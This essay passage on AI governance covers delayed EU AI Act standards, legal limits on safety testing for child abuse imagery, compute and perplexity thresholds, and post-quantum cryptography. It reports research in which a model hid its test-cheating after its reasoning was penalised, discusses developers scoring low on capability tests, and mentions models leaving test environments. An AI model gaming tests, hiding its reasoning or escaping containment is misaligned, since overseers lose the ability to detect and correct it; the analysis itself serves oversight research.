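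## How rules and techniques help and hinder each other

Whether the AI Act covers a model in training depends on wording lawmakers settled in 2024, before any such model had broken into another company's computers. Sceptics expect laws to keep falling behind in this way, because AI changes within months and statutes take years. But sometimes lawmakers finish first and have to wait for engineers. And in December 2026, governments could respond quickly to a new danger because cryptographers had started working on a solution ten years earlier.

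### A law that waited for its standards

From August 2026, companies that sell high-risk AI were supposed to meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Software for sorting job applications, for example, would have needed an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't specify whether that means 90% or 99%, or how to test it.

A harmonised standard would fill in such details. Under Article 40, the law presumes that a firm complies if it follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the duties the standard covers. A firm may use another method, but then it has to show that its method is good enough.

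In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that write European standards, to deliver the documents by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Standards bodies need agreement among national delegations, and most of their experts have other jobs. The subject was also unusually hard, because engineers have much less experience measuring whether software treats older applicants unfairly than measuring whether a lift is safe.

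The EU then postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744. They now start in December 2027 for software such as the CV sorter, a delay of 16 months, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, a delay of 12 months. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than those dates, but Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates. That was wise, because many people who write standards work for companies that will have to follow them, and a flexible date would have rewarded those companies for delaying the standards.

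The best argument for waiting is that regulators in 27 countries might each have interpreted "appropriate" differently, while small firms paid consultants to guess what it meant. But a duty can apply without a standard, and Article 41 already let the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards were late. The delay is also bad for the people the Act is meant to protect. The European Commission gives the example of hiring, where people may be unable to challenge a decision because they can't find out how the AI system made it.

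Romero-Moreno calls the year between the nudification ban and the high-risk duties a "governance vacuum". That term is too strong for hiring software, since discrimination and data protection law still apply to it. But rejected applicants will have to wait for the new records and checks that could help them prove their case.

### When a safety test is a crime

The obvious way to test whether an image generator can produce sexual images of children is to ask it for one, but doing so can be a crime in Britain. The Protection of Children Act 1978 forbids making an indecent photograph of a child, and since 1994 the ban has covered realistic fakes, so the tester makes an illegal image if the generator's safeguards fail.

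Testers can lawfully check the training data for known abuse images by comparing codes computed from the files. They can also test separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children, because a model that can do both may be able to combine them. But neither check shows whether the filters would stop someone who tried to make sexual images of children. Reuters' reporters could test Grok's safeguards with photographs of themselves because they were consenting adults, but there is no equivalent test for images of children.

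In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to solve this problem. Ministers would authorise AI companies and child-protection organisations to test models under strict conditions. The tests could also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, had just reported that confirmed cases involving AI-made images had risen from 199 to 426 in a year.

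A general exemption for research would give offenders an excuse, so it makes sense to name the testers in advance. But if ministers authorised only developers, no one outside a company could check its claims. Authorising independent organisations is therefore the more valuable part of the proposal.

Private rules can also obstruct testing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies' terms of service discourage outside research because people who probe a model's safeguards risk losing their accounts. They wanted companies to promise not to punish good-faith research.

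### Counting operations

Legislators wanted a way to identify the most capable models before anyone had tested them. They chose the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 applies above 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times as many, and New York and Illinois follow its template. California's total includes later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

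On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Another Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

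| Operations in training | EU duties for systemic risk | State laws on California's template |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Presumed to apply | Apply |
| Between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> | Presumed to apply | Do not apply to the model |
| Fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> | Apply only if the Commission designates the model | Do not apply to the model |

A model that took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train would be at six times the European threshold but well under the Californian one. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer under the state laws if any of its models exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>, and a commenter in the backslashN discussion notes that its largest, Mythos and Fable, may well do so. But the laws require a safety plan, reports on new models and reports of critical incidents only for models above the threshold. A rich company whose models all stayed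 below it would have no duties under these laws.

This is especially awkward for California because SB 53 is meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a paper by Ziosi and 12 others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock bad policies into law if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The information that companies report under SB 53 should help with that choice, but the state will learn less than it expected if the law doesn't cover most of a leading developer's new models.

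The threshold will probably miss more models as training methods improve. Suppose training a model takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and better methods then cut that to a third. An equally capable model would then take 10<sup>26</sup>, which is not *above* the threshold, and a second improvement of the same size would reduce that to about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. On 30 November, David Sacks objected that a proposed federal cutoff of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put the leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup>, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because most of the year's Claude models used less than ten times the proposed cutoff. A revenue test, like the $500 million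 threshold in the state laws, can also spare small firms, but it would exempt them even if their models were dangerous.

The same problem affects treaties that would rely on inspecting large data centres. backslashN worries that developers could soon train dangerous models with less computing power than inspectors monitor. Whether they could depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities require, which Kaplan's figure does not measure. But a secret project would be easier to hide if it needed fewer chips.

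Computation is still useful for deciding which models to look at first, but low computation is a poor reason to assume a model is safe to ignore.

### When a model learns to hide its shortcuts

A measure can also fail because people, or a training process, optimize for the score. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For instance, if the government ranks schools by exam results, the schools may teach children to pass exams, and the results then become a worse measure of what the children have learned.

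Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained an OpenAI model on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The model sometimes took shortcuts, for example by ending a program before all the tests had run, and often wrote its plan in its reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed such plans, the model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated.

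The model would have seemed more honest than it was to anyone who judged it only by its written reasoning. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure directly on that reasoning, even if they must accept some bad behaviour that they could otherwise train away.

A badly designed law could have the same effect. Suppose a regulator fined companies whenever their monitors found too many bad plans in a model's reasoning. The easiest way to avoid the fine would be to train the model not to write such plans down, and the regulator would lose one of its best sources of warning. A better rule would require companies to keep the monitor's results out of training and to tell the regulator if any got in by mistake. It could also require them to investigate each alarm, without punishing them for the number of alarms.

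### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI capabilities raises a similar problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the limits to depend partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 2 if the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half every time, and 4 if that probability is one quarter. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts better. They measure it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to write code or act as an assistant.

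Pachocki expects models to gain "further transformative capabilities" as their loss falls to about 0.68–0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Before crossing a proposed limit, developers would have to reach an agreed milestone, such as finding a successor to today's methods of monitoring written reasoning. The limit would apply regardless of how much of the development work AI did.

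A limit based on a model's loss has an advantage over one based on counting operations. If a company finds a training method that needs a tenth of the computation, its operation count falls but its loss does not, so the method doesn't help it avoid the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures. He also credits OpenAI with publishing figures that help its competitors.

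In his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He uses OpenAI's own models to show why. Anthropic scored them on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and Faisal gives the results:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
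|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to let the loss fall below 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Much of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic fears that developers under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

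Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used open-weight reasoning models to estimate how fast capabilities could still improve under a perplexity limit. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. A limit would then, at best, roughly halve the speed of progress. If the frontier would otherwise gain 20 points a year, models under the limit would still gain about 10. Ivanov isn't sure the estimate applies to the leading companies' models, especially once a limit gave those companies a strong reason to improve their models in other ways.

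Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 30. If one divides the paragraph into 20 tokens and the other into 30, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1.0. Measuring the loss per character would solve that problem, but companies also test on different texts. They would need a common text that none of them had used in training, and someone would have to keep it secret.

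Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would check the results. These measures are closer to what people fear, but a company can game them too. A company facing a capability limit benefits from a low score, and making a model do badly on a test is easier than making it do well. Several measures are still safer than one, because a model that fails the tests but does most of a company's research would look suspicious.

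The two proposals are closer than they appear. Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan supports sharing loss figures. A sharp fall in loss would be a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, but a steady loss would not prove that nothing important had changed. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's products improved enormously in those years.

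### Encryption that had a replacement

In December 2026, governments and companies reacted to a new danger within days. On the 2nd, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to new encryption. The same day, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). British and Australian agencies also called for a faster move, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

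Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained part of the reason in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the affected cryptography or publish their methods, and they do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

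The advice could be simple because a replacement already existed. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. In 2016, years before anyone expected such a machine, the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to submit alternatives and to attack one another's designs. It published the first three *post-quantum* standards in August 2024. They rely on different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. They had previously expected the move to take several years.

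Rules had also helped prepare for the change, since the NSA's programme for moving national security systems to the new methods already included a deadline of 1 January 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the real measure of readiness as *agility*, the ability to replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding the whole system. Organisations that can do this do not have to guess which method will fail next.

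A fast switch can't protect everything. Spies already collect encrypted messages that they hope to read later, and some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for this. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must last, *y* the number of years the switch will take and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. Some secrets will leak if

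*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a clinic must protect its patients' records for 20 years, switching to a new encryption method takes one year, and attackers need five years to break the old one. The last records encrypted with the old method must stay secret until 21 years from now, but attackers will be able to read them after five. A faster switch would protect more future records, but not copies that somebody has already made.

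The new methods could fail as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that a Claude model had helped researchers to seriously weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. No system in use was affected. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at this work, because cryptographers are still choosing among new methods. If the methods survive, people will have more reason to trust them. Green's optimism depends on AI not breaking all the alternatives, so it helps that one of NIST's first three standards rests on different mathematics from the other two.

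### Why cryptography went better

Cryptographers had already spent years developing a replacement in preparation for a different emergency, so the NSA could tell people which standards to move to. When models began to leave their test environments, a regulator could order stricter isolation, but it had no standard for agents that companies could use safely on the open internet.

Incentives also helped with encryption, since few companies profit when it is weak and cryptographers win respect by breaking each other's work. By contrast, an AI developer under a capability limit benefits from scoring low on tests, many of which it runs itself. A regulator can reduce this problem by letting outsiders choose the tests or by paying researchers who find ways to cheat them.

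The cryptography case was also easier because people broadly agree on what encryption should do, whereas they disagree on what counts as a fair hiring decision or an acceptable risk from AI. Better preparation would have produced the high-risk standards sooner, but it would not have removed those disagreements.

### Writing laws that people can update

Legislators can decide who may replace a measure that fails, even though they can't predict which one will fail next. Each choice makes the law's requirements less certain or gives elected politicians less control.

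| Method | How it keeps up | Cost in certainty | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in a statute, such as California's 10<sup>26</sup> | Legislators amend it | Low | Low, but they may never get round to it |
| Number an agency can change, such as the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> | The Commission changes it | Moderate | Moderate, because Parliament or national governments can object |
| Review clause | Officials recommend changes at set times | Low until the law changes | Low, but nobody has to follow the advice |
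| Code of practice | Experts revise it | Moderate | High, because companies help to write rules for themselves |
| "State of the art" duty | The requirement rises with good practice | High | High, because experts and courts decide what it means |

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, including the definition of a frontier model. Kaplan's disclosure gives the department a good reason to recommend a change in its first report, but only the legislature can change the law. The European Commission can change its threshold itself and can also designate a dangerous model that falls below it. Combining a threshold with the power to designate models is better than using a threshold alone, because developers can usually tell whether the law covers them and a clever training method doesn't guarantee an exemption.

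Codes and standards can contain far more detail than a statute, and experts can correct them without amending the statute itself. But few citizens know who writes them. Until recently, people often had to pay to read European standards, even ones with legal effect. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required free access to the ones in dispute. Publishing the drafts and the names of everyone who voted on them would help people judge whether industry had too much influence.

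A duty to follow the "state of the art" keeps up with new techniques without anyone rewriting it. It can also create demand for better ones, as the similar wording in Article 50 did for text watermarks. But a company may learn only in court that its method was out of date. And if the law treats common practice as good enough, an industry can keep the standard low if its companies are all slow to improve.

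An American court dealt with that problem in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings that led other crews to seek shelter. The court held the owner responsible even though few tug owners supplied radios, because radios were cheap and available and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Lawmakers could write the same principle into AI law by requiring the best safeguard available at a reasonable cost, whether or not competitors use it.

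That would still leave companies unsure what a court will accept. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of safeguards it considers sufficient and giving notice before removing one. Developers would then know what was expected of them for a year or so. The legislature would still set the duty and the penalties, which need to change much less often than the techniques.
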